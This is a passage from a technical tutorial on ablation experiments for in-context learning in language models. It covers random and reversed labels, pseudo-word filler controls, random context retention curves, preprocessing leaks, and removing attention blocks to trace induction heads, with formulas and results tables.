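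Invented labels on film reviews leave the model with little to learn. If it can already tell praise from complaint, it only has to learn from the examples which label goes with which class, and with two classes that is one bit of information. Kossen and colleagues set a harder test with private messages between two of their paper's authors. The model had to say who wrote each message, and the answers could not have appeared in any public training text. LLaMA-2 models did significantly better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. The models may already have had a general idea of how writers differ, but they could only have learned these two writers' habits from the examples.

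### Copying random tokens

Niu and colleagues removed familiar content altogether. In their simplest task, the prompt contains a sequence of random tokens followed by a target token, then some unrelated random tokens, then the first sequence again. The model has to produce the target. Without the first occurrence, it could only guess from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so practically the whole score is context gain.

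The experiment used 1,000 prompts per setting on the Pythia models, an open-weight family that ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On ten-token sequences, accuracy was 3.0% for the smallest model, 51.8% at 160 million parameters and 99.3% at 410 million. Every larger model scored at least 98.6%. The models cannot have memorised these sequences, so they must be using the context.

Small changes to the task made the largest model much less reliable. When Niu and colleagues inserted ten random tokens between the sequence and the target, with a different ten in each occurrence, its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, the examples showed that the answer was always the word in a certain position in a list of four. The model got 90.1% right when the answer was the last word and 77.8% when it was the first, but only 22.4% when it was the second, which is slightly below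 the 25% expected from picking one of the four words at random.

Accuracy on the copying task was also lower for rarer tokens. Most model developers do not publish token counts, so Niu and colleagues used each token's index in the tokenizer as a rough guide to its frequency, since tokenizers of this type usually assign lower indices to more common strings. Across ranges of the index, the correlation between index and accuracy was −0.76 for the largest Pythia model.

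They conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but is not a symbolic algorithm that works regardless of its inputs. The evidence that it is more than memorisation is very strong, but whether it is a symbolic algorithm depends on what counts as one. Training adjusts the embeddings of rare tokens less often, so the model may be running the same copying procedure on poorer representations of those tokens. Earlier work on induction heads had claimed that the procedure copies any token equally well, and the results do rule that out.

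### Filler is not neutral

Replacing the examples with meaningless text keeps the length the same and adds no information, but the text may still affect the model's answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Robustness* by placing 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of three to eight letters) before ordinary benchmark questions. For each question, they sampled 20 answers with the filler and 20 without.

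Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in accuracy on question $i$. The usual summary is the average of $\Delta_i$, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues also report the average of $|\Delta_i|$, which avoids this cancellation, and the average loss on the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most. The table gives some of their results, in percentage points, on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge.

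| Model and test | Average change | Average absolute change | Loss on the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The filler left gpt-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro unchanged while costing it about 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions.

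Random sampling would produce some absolute change even if the filler had no effect, and picking the worst-hit questions exaggerates their losses. The last two columns therefore show values after Zhang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this noise. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, they observed an average absolute change of 6.7 points and subtracted 2.1. They also selected the worst-hit questions using one set of samples and measured the loss using another, which gave a similar result of 29.0 points.

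Even ten tokens of pseudo-words flipped some predictions. Longer filler generally had larger effects, and it affected different questions. For gpt-5.4, the changes from 10 tokens and from 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08. So filler can change predictions whether it is short or matches the length of the missing examples. Letting the models reason before answering reduced these effects but did not eliminate them.

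Zhang and colleagues added filler to questions that had no examples, so their figures don't measure how much filler would distort a few-shot experiment. If filler had the same effect there as it did for gemini-3.1-flash-lite on GPQA, a control with filler would score 8.5 points higher than one with a bare question, and any gain from context would look 8.5 points smaller. The risk is greater for claims about single items, because the filler itself may have changed the answer. Testing several fillers alongside plain deletion would show how much the result depends on the choice.

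### Replacing one ingredient at a time

Removing the examples shows whether they matter. To find out which part of them matters, researchers keep the examples and replace one ingredient.

Min and colleagues made this approach well known in 2022. Replacing the examples' labels with random ones lowered performance so little that they called correct labels "not required". Unlike in the Gaussian tasks, the model could get the rule from its weights, so they then asked what the examples contributed other than the rule.

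| Replacement | What it removes | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the correct set | The mapping from inputs to labels | Down 0–5 points in nearly all models |
| Sentences from an unrelated corpus as inputs | The kind of text to expect | Down 3–16 points in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words as labels | The set of possible answers | Down 5–16 points with direct scoring, 0–2 with channel scoring |
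| Inputs alone, or labels alone | The pairing of inputs with labels | Close to having no examples, or worse |

Direct scoring measures how probable each label is given the input. Channel scoring measures how probable the input is given each label, so the model never has to produce a label. This may be why the choice of label words hardly mattered with channel scoring.

Random labels contain no information about the mapping, but with two classes, labels that are all wrong contain as much information as correct ones. A learner that followed the wrong labels would get nearly every query wrong. In most of Min and colleagues' set-ups, examples with wrong labels still helped, which is stronger evidence than the random-label result that those models were relying on their weights. There were exceptions that the averages don't show. For example, random labels lowered GPT-J's score on a set of financial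 news sentences by nearly 14 points.

Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with larger models and measured the log-likelihood of the correct label as well as accuracy. For LLaMA-2-70B, random labels lowered the log-likelihood by 0.04 to 0.80 on all nine tasks. Across their models, random labels almost always hurt performance wherever the model had done better than guessing with correct labels. They suggest that Min and colleagues saw so little effect because they measured only accuracy and similar scores, mostly used 16 examples, tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which the models were barely better than guessing.

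The number of examples cannot be the whole explanation. When Min and colleagues varied it for two models, random labels mostly lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points. But these models had only 774 million and 6 billion parameters. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* found that the gap between correct and random labels was small in small models and grew with both model size and the number of examples. The 2022 result now looks like a finding about the smaller models of its time that does not reliably apply to larger ones.

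The effect of random labels also depends on which examples are chosen. When *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) selected examples that resembled the query, random labels clearly hurt performance on almost all datasets. The label of a similar example is presumably more useful to the model than the label of an unrelated one.

### Recognising a task and learning it

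*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* replaces the labels in the examples to separate task recognition from task learning. A model given random labels can only recognize the task, while one given invented labels has to learn how they pair with the inputs. Averaged over 16 datasets, scores with random labels were well above chance even for models of 350 million parameters, but they stayed roughly flat as the models grew or more examples were added. Scores with invented labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with invented labels as with ordinary, correct ones.

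The prompts with invented labels also omit the task description, so the two conditions differ in more than their labels. The paper concedes that learning invented labels might be an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model connects the examples to a concept it already has. The growth with scale shows that larger models make better use of the pairing, but not that they learn new concepts from it.

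Reversing the labels in the examples tests how far they can override what a model learned in training. When Krishna Kumar reversed every label, 52.6% of predictions on SST-2 matched the reversed labels. A model that ignored the labels and kept an accuracy of around 90% would have matched them about 10% of the time, so the examples had a large effect but did not fully determine the predictions. Kossen and colleagues also found that performance on labels that contradict a model's training tends to level off before the model fully adopts them. That limit may not be universal. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model did adopt reversed labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

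### Leaks around the control

A no-context control fails if information from the removed examples still reaches the model, and it is easy to overlook preprocessing as a route. Forecasting models often rescale their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Suppose the earlier readings in a series have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the query is a window of recent readings around 20. If the software computes the scale from the earlier readings before dropping them, the rescaled query has values around 2. These values indicate that the series is now two standard deviations above its usual level, which the control was supposed to hide. The model's no-context score may rise, making the examples seem less useful than they are. The scale has to come from the query alone or from fixed values set during training.

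The scoring rule can also leak information that the examples would otherwise provide. In Min and colleagues' no-example condition, the program picks the most probable answer from the list of valid labels, so the context gain excludes any help the examples would have given in identifying those labels.

To catch the first kind of leak, an experimenter can keep the query, swap the examples that the control is meant to drop for different ones, and rerun the whole pipeline from the raw data. The model's output probabilities should be identical in both runs, apart from rounding. This check won't detect a leak through a list of valid labels, because that list stays the same whichever examples are used.

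## What does randomly keeping part of the context measure?

Two models can score the same with the full context and the same with no context, even if one needs a particular example and the other can use any one of eight. Their scores differ when part of the context is missing. Random retention tests models on partial contexts by keeping each piece of the context with probability $p$, the retention fraction, and dropping the rest.

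### The procedure

1. Choose several values of $p$, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
2. For each query, draw a random mask that keeps each context token with probability $p$, independently of the others. Leave the query whole.
3. Either keep the gaps, by blocking attention to the dropped tokens so that the survivors stay at their original positions, or close them, by moving the survivors together.
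4. Run the model, then repeat with new masks and new queries.
5. Plot the average score against $p$, including the full-context score at $p = 1$ and the no-context score at $p = 0$.

The experimenter can also drop whole examples, so that one random draw keeps or removes all the tokens of an example together.

You can learn little about a single query from a single mask. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) removed one token at a time from reasoning questions and ran each version 100 times. On one question that the model always got right, removing "hard" from "hard-working" cut accuracy to about 0%. On another that it usually got wrong, several different removals raised accuracy to nearly 100%. These effects average out over a thousand queries, so one new mask per query is enough to estimate the overall curve. Estimating the success rate on a particular query takes many masks, since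 with ten the estimate can easily be off by 16 percentage points.

### What survives

Suppose the context has 32 examples of two tokens each, an input and its label. With $p = 0.5$, about half of the 64 tokens survive whether the experimenter drops individual tokens or whole examples. Dropping whole examples leaves about 16 examples intact, while dropping tokens independently leaves only about 8, because both tokens of an example survive with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

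| Method | Tokens left | Complete examples left | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop tokens at random | 32 on average | 8 on average | About 16 examples lose one half |
| Drop whole examples at random | 32 on average | 16 on average | None within an example |
| Keep only the latest 32 tokens | 32 | 16 | All the survivors are close to the query |

Token dropping is more likely to damage longer examples. At $p = 0.5$, a seven-token example, like those in the foo/bar prompt, keeps all its tokens less than 1% of the time, though a sentence can often lose a word and still be clearly good or bad news.

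Closing the gaps also causes a problem, because it puts tokens side by side that were originally apart. The token after a survivor survives with probability $p$, so only a fraction $p$ of neighbouring pairs in the shortened context were neighbours before. In a context of alternating inputs and labels, this creates false examples. If the label of one example and the input of the next are both removed, the first example's input ends up beside the second example's label.

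The share of false examples is easy to work out. Let $q$ be the probability that the token after a surviving input is now a label. Either the input's own label survives, with probability $p$, or that label and the next input both disappear, with probability $(1-p)^2$, and the situation repeats. Ignoring the end of the context,

$$q = p + (1-p)^2 q$$

The second term covers the false pairs, so they make up a fraction $(1-p)^2$ of all apparent pairs, or 25% at $p = 0.5$ and 56% at $p = 0.25$. With two equally common classes, half of the false pairs have the right label by chance, which leaves 12.5% and 28% of the apparent examples mislabelled. An experimenter who closes the gaps therefore adds label noise as well as removing information.

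In Chaudhry and Gadkari's Gaussian tasks, each example occupies one position and the order of examples doesn't matter. Dropping a token is therefore the same as dropping an example, and none of this happens.

Truncation keeps only the latest tokens. This avoids false pairs, but it changes both the amount of context and its distance from the query. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) used truncation on an LSTM, a kind of network that was common in language modelling before transformers. Keeping the latest 150 tokens on one dataset, or 250 on another, brought perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) within about 1% of its value with unlimited context. We can't tell from these results whether the model could have done as well with 150 tokens from further back.

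The same study used random deletion as a control for the number of missing tokens. Deleting all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from a 300-token context, except those in the last five tokens, raised perplexity by about 65%. Deleting the same number of tokens at random raised it by 17%. Deleting function words, such as "the" and "of", raised it by about 15%, much the same as random deletion. Without the control, the 15% might have looked like evidence that function words are especially important at that distance.

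### The curve that each strategy predicts

In the simplest case, the model gets its full score when the material it needs is kept and its no-context score when it isn't. On average, the share of the context gain that remains then equals the probability that the needed material is kept.

A query that depends on one particular example keeps a share $p$ of its gain when the experimenter drops whole examples, so the curve is a straight line. A query that depends on two particular tokens, such as an input and its label, keeps a share $p^2$ when the experimenter drops tokens. If any one of $m$ examples would do, the model fails only when all $m$ disappear, so the share is

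$$1-(1-p)^m$$

With $m = 8$ and $p = 0.25$, this is 0.90, so removing three quarters of the context leaves 90% of the gain.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, derive the version for a fixed budget, in which the experimenter keeps exactly $B$ of $L$ pieces:

$$1-\binom{L-m}{B}\Big/\binom{L}{B}$$

If 8 of the 32 examples are useful and exactly 8 are kept at random, at least one useful example remains in about 93% of draws. This is slightly higher than when each example is kept or dropped independently, because the number kept no longer varies.

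All these curves follow from one general rule. Let $z_i$ be 1 if piece $i$ survives and 0 if it doesn't. Any score that depends on which pieces survive can be written as a sum over groups of pieces, with a weight for each group multiplied by the product of its $z_i$. For a group of $k$ pieces, that product averages $p^k$ over the random masks. The average score is therefore

$$S(p) = C_0 + C_1 p + C_2 p^2 + \dots$$

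where $C_k$ adds up the weights of all the groups of size $k$, and $C_0$ is the no-context score. Two interchangeable examples, for instance, give $2p - p^2$. *SPEX* (2025) uses a related expansion to explain a language model's output and reports that a small number of small groups usually account for most of it. But the curve only contains the totals, so it cannot identify the groups, and positive and negative weights of the same size cancel.

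A model might also use its examples to estimate probabilities by counting. Suppose there are $M$ possible outcomes with true probabilities $\pi_j$, and the model estimates each one by its frequency $\hat\pi_j$ among $n$ observations. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, work out the expected error. The extra log loss from using the estimates is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for small errors is approximately

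$$\frac12\sum_j \frac{(\hat\pi_j-\pi_j)^2}{\pi_j}$$

The squared error of a frequency averages $\pi_j(1-\pi_j)/n$. Substituting this cancels the $\pi_j$ in the denominator and leaves

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_j(1-\pi_j) = \frac{M-1}{2n}$$

With 5 outcomes and 200 observations, the error is 0.01 nats. Dropping half the observations doubles it to about 0.02. The curve is therefore nearly flat near $p = 1$ and gets steeper as $p$ falls. The formula stops working when only a few observations remain.

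The right value of $n$ depends on what counts as an observation. Bao and colleagues studied a transformer that forecasts sequences, so each observation is a step from one state to the next. In the simplest case, a step consists of two neighbouring tokens, and both must be kept for the step to count. If the removed tokens leave gaps, $p = 0.5$ preserves about 50 of 200 steps and the error quadruples to 0.04 nats. If the gaps are closed, the counts also include steps between tokens that used to be further apart. These counts converge on a mixture of one-step, two-step and longer transitions, so even an unlimited context would give the wrong answer.

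### Strategies that the curve cannot separate

The table shows what share of the gain each strategy would keep. The last row is for the averaging rule from Chaudhry and Gadkari's Task A. It compares the rule's scores on 8, 16 and 24 examples, split evenly between the classes, with its score on all 32.

| Strategy | $p=0.25$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a particular pair of tokens | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
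| Needs one particular example | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Needs any one of two examples | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Needs any one of four examples | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Needs any one of eight examples | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Averages all 32 examples | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

A learner that averages all 32 examples and one that looks for any of four particular examples work very differently, but their shares differ by at most 0.06 in this table. The context gain on Task A is about 29 points, so the two accuracy curves would stay within two points of each other. With 1,000 queries per point, sampling error could easily hide that difference.

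Lu and colleagues' forecasting model kept 29% of its gain on the weather data and 43% on the power-grid data with a quarter of its examples, and 86% on both with three quarters. These results and those at one half fit a model that needs one particular example about as well as a model that needs any one of two. The published errors are too close together to decide between them.

Recording the masks lets researchers find out which pieces mattered. *ContextCite* (2024) fits a linear model that predicts the change in a response from which parts of the context were kept. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the method as drawing random masks, running the model once on each, and using a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. On Task A, a learner that looks for one of four examples should produce four large weights, while an averaging learner should produce many small ones.

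A simpler method gives each example the average score of the random subsets that contain it. *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models* (2026) states that the required number of subsets grows as $n/(k\epsilon^2)$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $k$ the size of each subset and $\epsilon$ the acceptable error. The factor $n/k$ appears because each example is in a fraction $k/n$ of the subsets. Halving the error takes four times as many subsets.

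Removing pieces one at a time takes less computation but misses redundancy, because with eight interchangeable examples no single removal has any effect. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) defines the interaction between two tokens as the harm from deleting both minus the sum of the harms from deleting each alone. This is positive for exact copies, since deleting either one does nothing and deleting both does all the damage. It is negative when both tokens are needed, because deleting either one already does all the damage. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues instead expect a negative interaction for redundant tokens.

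Their experiments also show how a curve can resemble a simple formula by accident. They kept 80%, 60% and 50% of the tokens in each prompt. On mathematics problems, one version of their method cut the share that Llama-3 8B solved from 78.6% to 50.0%, 24.3% and 14.6%. These are 0.64, 0.31 and 0.19 of the original score, not far from the 0.64, 0.36 and 0.25 that $p^2$ predicts. This resemblance is no evidence that each problem depends on one pair of tokens, because the method kept the tokens that a separate model had ranked as most important, rather than a random subset. It also pruned the problems themselves, and a mathematics problem can become unsolvable when it loses any one of several numbers.

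### Two explanations for a flat curve

Suppose a model scores 80% with the full context, with a random half of it, and with a random quarter. The context may be redundant, so that almost any part of it is enough, or the model may not use the context and get its answers from its weights. Testing the model with no context distinguishes these cases. If it scores 50%, the context adds 30 points, and the score stayed at 80% with less context because the context is redundant. If it still scores 80%, the context adds nothing to accuracy.

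The rest of the curve may not indicate that a steep drop is coming. With eight interchangeable examples, 90% of the gain remains at $p = 0.25$, 57% at $p = 0.1$ and 34% at $p = 0.05$. An experiment that never keeps less than a quarter of the context would miss nearly all of the decline.

Li and colleagues found that both explanations apply to models that answer questions about images. For each question a model had originally answered correctly, they ran ten trials, dropping image tokens at random in each. In most of the settings they tested on several common benchmarks, the answers to more than 80% of these questions stayed correct in at least eight trials. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, the answers to 48% of the questions stayed correct in three trials or fewer. TextVQA answers are often in one small part of the image, so the image tokens are less redundant.

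The model originally got some questions wrong but answered them correctly in every random trial. When the trials kept 196 image tokens, the model also got about 45% of these questions right with no image at all. When they kept 16, the figure was 76%. Many of the apparent improvements therefore came from guesses based on the text of the question. Dropping tokens probably did remove distractions from the image in some of the other cases, but without the text-only control, one might have explained the guesses that way too.

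Equal average scores don't quite prove that the context has no effect on a model's answers, because changes to individual answers can cancel out, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' filler experiments. *Contrast Matters* (2026) measures in-weights learning by how similar a model's predictions are with a random context and with an empty one. High similarity is better evidence than equal average scores that the random context has no effect.

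*Learning What to Remember* (2025) fine-tuned small text classifiers to work with a limited number of tokens. A version that kept a random 30% of each film review still classified 85.1% correctly on IMDb, where the two classes are equally common and guessing scores 50%. A learned method for choosing which tokens to keep scored 92.3%. The tokens came from the review being classified, and there were no worked examples. The score with random tokens shows clear redundancy in the reviews, since a long review usually contains many words that reveal the writer's opinion and a random sample tends to include some.

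Whole examples can be redundant too. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that random examples are nearly as effective as ones chosen for their similarity to the query once the prompt contains a large number of them. But a flat curve can also occur when examples differ greatly in usefulness. In *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), a model succeeded in 67.9% of 280 trials with five random demonstrations out of twenty, compared with 72.5% with all twenty. A gap that small could be chance, and it fits both redundant examples and a model that ignores them. Yet picking the demonstrations with the highest measured usefulness raised the score by 10 points over random picks. In a repeat of the experiment, these scored 80.0%, against 71.1% for all twenty. These results show that the model used the demonstrations and that some were more useful than others.

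Even if the examples are firmly shown to be redundant, the remaining ones may provide only the answer format. Repeating the whole curve with random labels would help test this. If the new curve were just as high and just as flat, the redundant information could not be the pairing of inputs with labels.

Some studies reduce the curve to a single number. *Mask World Model* (2026) tests robot controllers by dropping between 10% and 90% of their visual tokens, dividing each success rate by the rate with all tokens, and averaging the results. This average measures robustness, but it would be a misleading measure of context use because a controller that ignored its camera would get a perfect score of 1. Averaging the share of the context gain that survives avoids this problem. Over all values of $p$, that average is $1/3$ if the model needs two particular examples, $1/2$ if it needs one particular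 example, and $m/(m+1)$ if any one of $m$ examples is enough.

### Training on the ablated text

The predicted curves leave out the damage that unfamiliar input does to a finished model. O'Connor and Andreas avoided that damage by training a separate model for each condition. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the average log loss on the next token, their measure, the share of usable information that an ablation removes, is

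$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{none}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}$$

The measure is one minus the share of usable information that survives the ablation, with log loss as the score. Information is "usable" if a model of the given kind can extract it. Three models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, were trained: one with an extra 512 tokens of earlier text, one without them, and one with an ablated version of them. When an ablation deleted words, the gaps were closed and padding was added at the start to keep the length the same.

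They deleted tokens by type of word rather than at random, but their results show what random deletion would disturb. The table gives the percentage of usable information that each change removed, for the first 256 tokens after the altered text and for the next 256.

| Change to the earlier text | First 256 tokens | Next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
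| Shuffle groups of three words, each kept intact | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace with the 512 tokens before it | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling all the words removed 84% of what the distant text contributed, even though it deleted nothing. Keeping groups of three together reduced the loss to 50%, so short runs of words matter a lot. Random token dropping breaks up most of these runs, since three consecutive words all survive with probability $p^3$, or 12.5% at $p = 0.5$. Which words remain also matters, since keeping only nouns and verbs removed just 13% of the usable information for the first 256 tokens, despite breaking up most of the runs. A random mask drops nouns and verbs as often as other words, so it should do more harm than a selective deletion of the same size.

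These percentages are large shares of a small benefit, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, or 0.04 nats per token. Examples of a new task can help far more, so the percentages for Wikipedia text may not apply to few-shot prompts.

Deleting words only at test time can lead to a different conclusion than retraining without them. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) removed punctuation, articles and other common words from the prompts of already trained language models. Accuracy fell, especially on a benchmark with facts hidden in about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The paper concludes that models store important information about the context at these tokens. O'Connor and Andreas's retrained models, by contrast, predicted distant text slightly better when only the content words remained. The results are compatible, because a model trained with full stops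 may store a summary of a sentence at its full stop and lose it when the full stop is removed, while a model trained without them could store the summary somewhere else.

For random retention, the equivalent would be to train a model on randomly masked contexts. One model could cover every value of $p$ if $p$ varied during training. The training contexts would have to include the same kind of gaps as the test contexts, because the model O'Connor and Andreas trained on truncated contexts still performed poorly when words were deleted.

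### A gain that levels off

*CellMSA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer that represents a cell by how active each of its genes is, and varies how much context the model receives. The context consists of related cells, without answers attached. A separate module compares the target cell with the context cells, summarises how pairs of genes vary together, and uses the summary to adjust attention between genes in the target cell.

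Zhao and colleagues removed the module, then the context cells, then every context cell from outside the target's experimental batch. The table shows how accurately the model sorted kidney cells into three states of health, and how well the predicted effects of switching off genes or otherwise disturbing a cell correlated with the actual effects.

| Version | Accuracy, cell state | Correlation, response to disturbance |
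|---|---|---|
| No context module | 0.854 | 0.355 |
| Module but no context cells | 0.878 | 0.389 |
| Context from the same batch only | 0.929 | 0.400 |
| Full model | 0.958 | 0.433 |

The context cells add 8.0 points of accuracy over giving the module only the target cell. The total gain over the version without the module is 10.4 points, but the module adds 2.4 of those with the target cell alone. Context from the same batch preserves 64% of the gain in accuracy but only 25% of the gain in correlation, so the two tasks depend on different parts of the context.

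On the kidney task, accuracy rose with the number of context cells and levelled off at about 40. The plateau could mean that 40 cells contain all the useful information, but there are at least three other explanations. Pretraining used exactly 40 context cells per target, so the model was never trained on a larger context. The retrieval method for test cells picks the nearest neighbours first, so each additional cell resembles the target less. The module also averages over the cells, which gives diminishing returns even if every cell is equally informative. The variance of an average of independent measurements is inversely proportional to their number, so going from 40 cells to 80 reduces it by only a sixth as much as going from 10 to 40.

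Keeping a random part of the context could distinguish between some of these explanations. If 20 cells drawn at random from the nearest 80 did as well as the nearest 20, the falling similarity would not explain the plateau. Pretraining another model with 80 context cells would test whether the plateau shifts with the context length used in pretraining.

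## What does removing attention blocks show?

Researchers can find out which part of the network uses the examples by removing attention blocks instead of context tokens, as long as they keep track of what else each removal takes out.

### One sublayer or the whole block

A common form of the transformer block, as the course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) write it, is

$$H = X + \mathrm{att}(\mathrm{norm}_1(X)), \qquad Y = H + \mathrm{ffn}(\mathrm{norm}_2(H))$$

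Here $X$ and $Y$ are the residual stream at every position before and after the block. The two norms rescale the vector at each position separately. Removing the attention sublayer leaves $Y = X + \mathrm{ffn}(\mathrm{norm}_2(X))$, so the feedforward layer still runs. Removing the whole block leaves $Y = X$, so if the score falls, the missing feedforward layer could be the cause.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examines models that combine attention with other ways of moving information between positions. In a Qwen model, the ablation replaced a layer's output with its input, which also removed the feedforward layer. In a Falcon model, where attention and the alternative run side by side, the ablation set one of them to zero and kept the feedforward layer. The paper warns against comparing the two effects as if they came from the same intervention.

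### Why a model without attention has no context

Let $t_i$ be the token at position $i$. The residual stream there starts as

$$x_i^{(0)} = e(t_i) + p_i$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding and $p_i$ marks its position. This depends only on $t_i$ and $i$. Without attention, each block computes

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{ffn}\big(\mathrm{norm}(x_i^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

With all attention blocks removed, if the vector at position $i$ depends only on $t_i$ and $i$ before a remaining block, the same is true after it, and therefore after every block. The model computes its answer from the vector at the last position, so two prompts of the same length with the same last token must get the same answer, whatever examples they contain.

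The proof holds for any weights, so training cannot change the result. A model with only position-wise feedforward layers is a no-context model. The only information it can have about the context is its length, through $p_i$, and models that use position only inside attention lack even that. The proof doesn't cover networks that mix information across positions in some other way.

### The query disappears too

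In the foo/bar prompt, removing all attention hides the sentence to classify as well as the examples, so the fall in accuracy could overstate how much the model uses the examples. On Krishna Kumar's film reviews, Llama scored 92.5% with examples and 90.4% without them. If every prompt ended with the same token at the same position, the model without attention would give the same answer to every review and score about 50% on balanced classes. Only 2.1 points of that 42.5-point fall would come from losing the examples, and the other 40.4 would come from losing the review.

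Removing attention blocks can stop the model from using its examples and from combining information across the query's tokens. An experimenter can separate these two effects by also running the intact model without examples, or by blocking attention from the query to the examples while leaving attention within the query alone. Neither is necessary if the query is a single token.

### What baseline is left?

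Given a one-token query, a feedforward-only model can only use that token to predict the answer. On ordinary text, it is at best a bigram model, which predicts the next word from how often each word follows the current one. If the token is a vector of measurements, the model is an ordinary classifier with a fixed rule learned during training, and it scores only 50% on the Gaussian tasks.

Removing the examples but keeping the attention blocks gives much the same baseline as removing the blocks. A query token on its own can attend only to itself, so each head adds only $W_O W_V x$, a linear function of the token's existing vector. This fits Lu and colleagues' results on the weather data, where the two versions performed almost identically.

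For a time series, the baseline depends on how much of the series one token holds. With Lu and colleagues' 512-value tokens, the feedforward-only model is a forecaster with a fixed window of 512 steps. If each token holds one value, the model has only the latest value to work with. How much that matters depends on the data. Suppose

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has a variance of 1. If $a$ is 0.9 in every series, the weights can store it. Predicting $0.9x_t$ gives a mean squared error of 1, which is the best possible, so attention isn't needed. Now suppose $a$ is 0.9 in half of the series and −0.9 in the other half. The latest value gives no clue to which kind of series it came from, so the best forecast is zero. The error is then the variance of the series, $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.3$. A model with attention could work out the sign from earlier steps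 and get close to 1.

### Tracing an induction head through two blocks

Removing attention from only one of two blocks is more informative than removing it from both, because information from the examples can still reach the answer through the other block. The result depends on whether the computation has to move information between tokens once or twice.

Induction requires two steps. In the sequence A B C D A, the correct next token is B because B followed the earlier A.

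| Position | Token | What attention in block 1 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing, since no token comes before it |
| 2 | B | The previous token was A |
| 3 | C | The previous token was B |
| 4 | D | The previous token was C |
| 5 | A | The previous token was D |

In block 2, the induction head at position 5 compares the current token, A, with the previous-token information at every position. It finds a match at position 2 and copies the token there, B.

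*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each can do this without any feedforward layers. The head in block 1 needs only relative position, since it always attends one step back, while the head in block 2 needs only to compare content.

The mechanism fails if either block loses its attention, but for different reasons:

- **Without attention in block 1**, position 2 contains only B. The head in block 2 can find the earlier A, but nothing at position 2 indicates that B came after it.
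- **Without attention in block 2**, position 2 records that A came before B, but this information never reaches position 5. The last position contains only A and the token before it, D.

One attention layer can still make some use of the context. It can apply associations stored in the weights, so that "Berlin" earlier in a text makes "German" more likely after "speaks". It can also make any word that has already appeared more likely to appear again. In the foo/bar prompt, this would favour both labels without indicating which one goes with bad news, so the log loss might fall a lot while the choice between the labels stayed at chance.

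Other ways of using examples may need attention to move information between positions only once. In Chaudhry and Gadkari's Task A, each label shares a position with its numbers. One head can therefore average the class 1 examples while another averages the class 0 examples, and a later feedforward layer can compare the query with the two averages. In principle, the attention in either block would be enough. The table gives the expected results for small models retrained with attention removed, assuming a one-token query.

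| Attention removed from | Induction | Averaging on Task A | Answering from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | Fails | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| Block 2 | Fails | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| Both blocks | Fails | Fails | Can succeed |

Retraining after removing a block matters because a model trained with both blocks might have split the averaging between them. Removing one at test time could then hurt performance a lot, even though one block is enough for the task.

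### How large would a single layer have to be?

A single attention layer could perform induction if it were large enough. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that for a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, $m$ numbers per vector and $p$ bits per number, the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed while $p$ grows only in proportion to $\log n$.

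The proof turns the task into a communication problem. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob needs one of them but can't tell her which. If only Alice can send a message, it has to contain at least $k$ bits. Now put Alice's bits $f_i$ into a sequence with markers $e_i$ from Bob:

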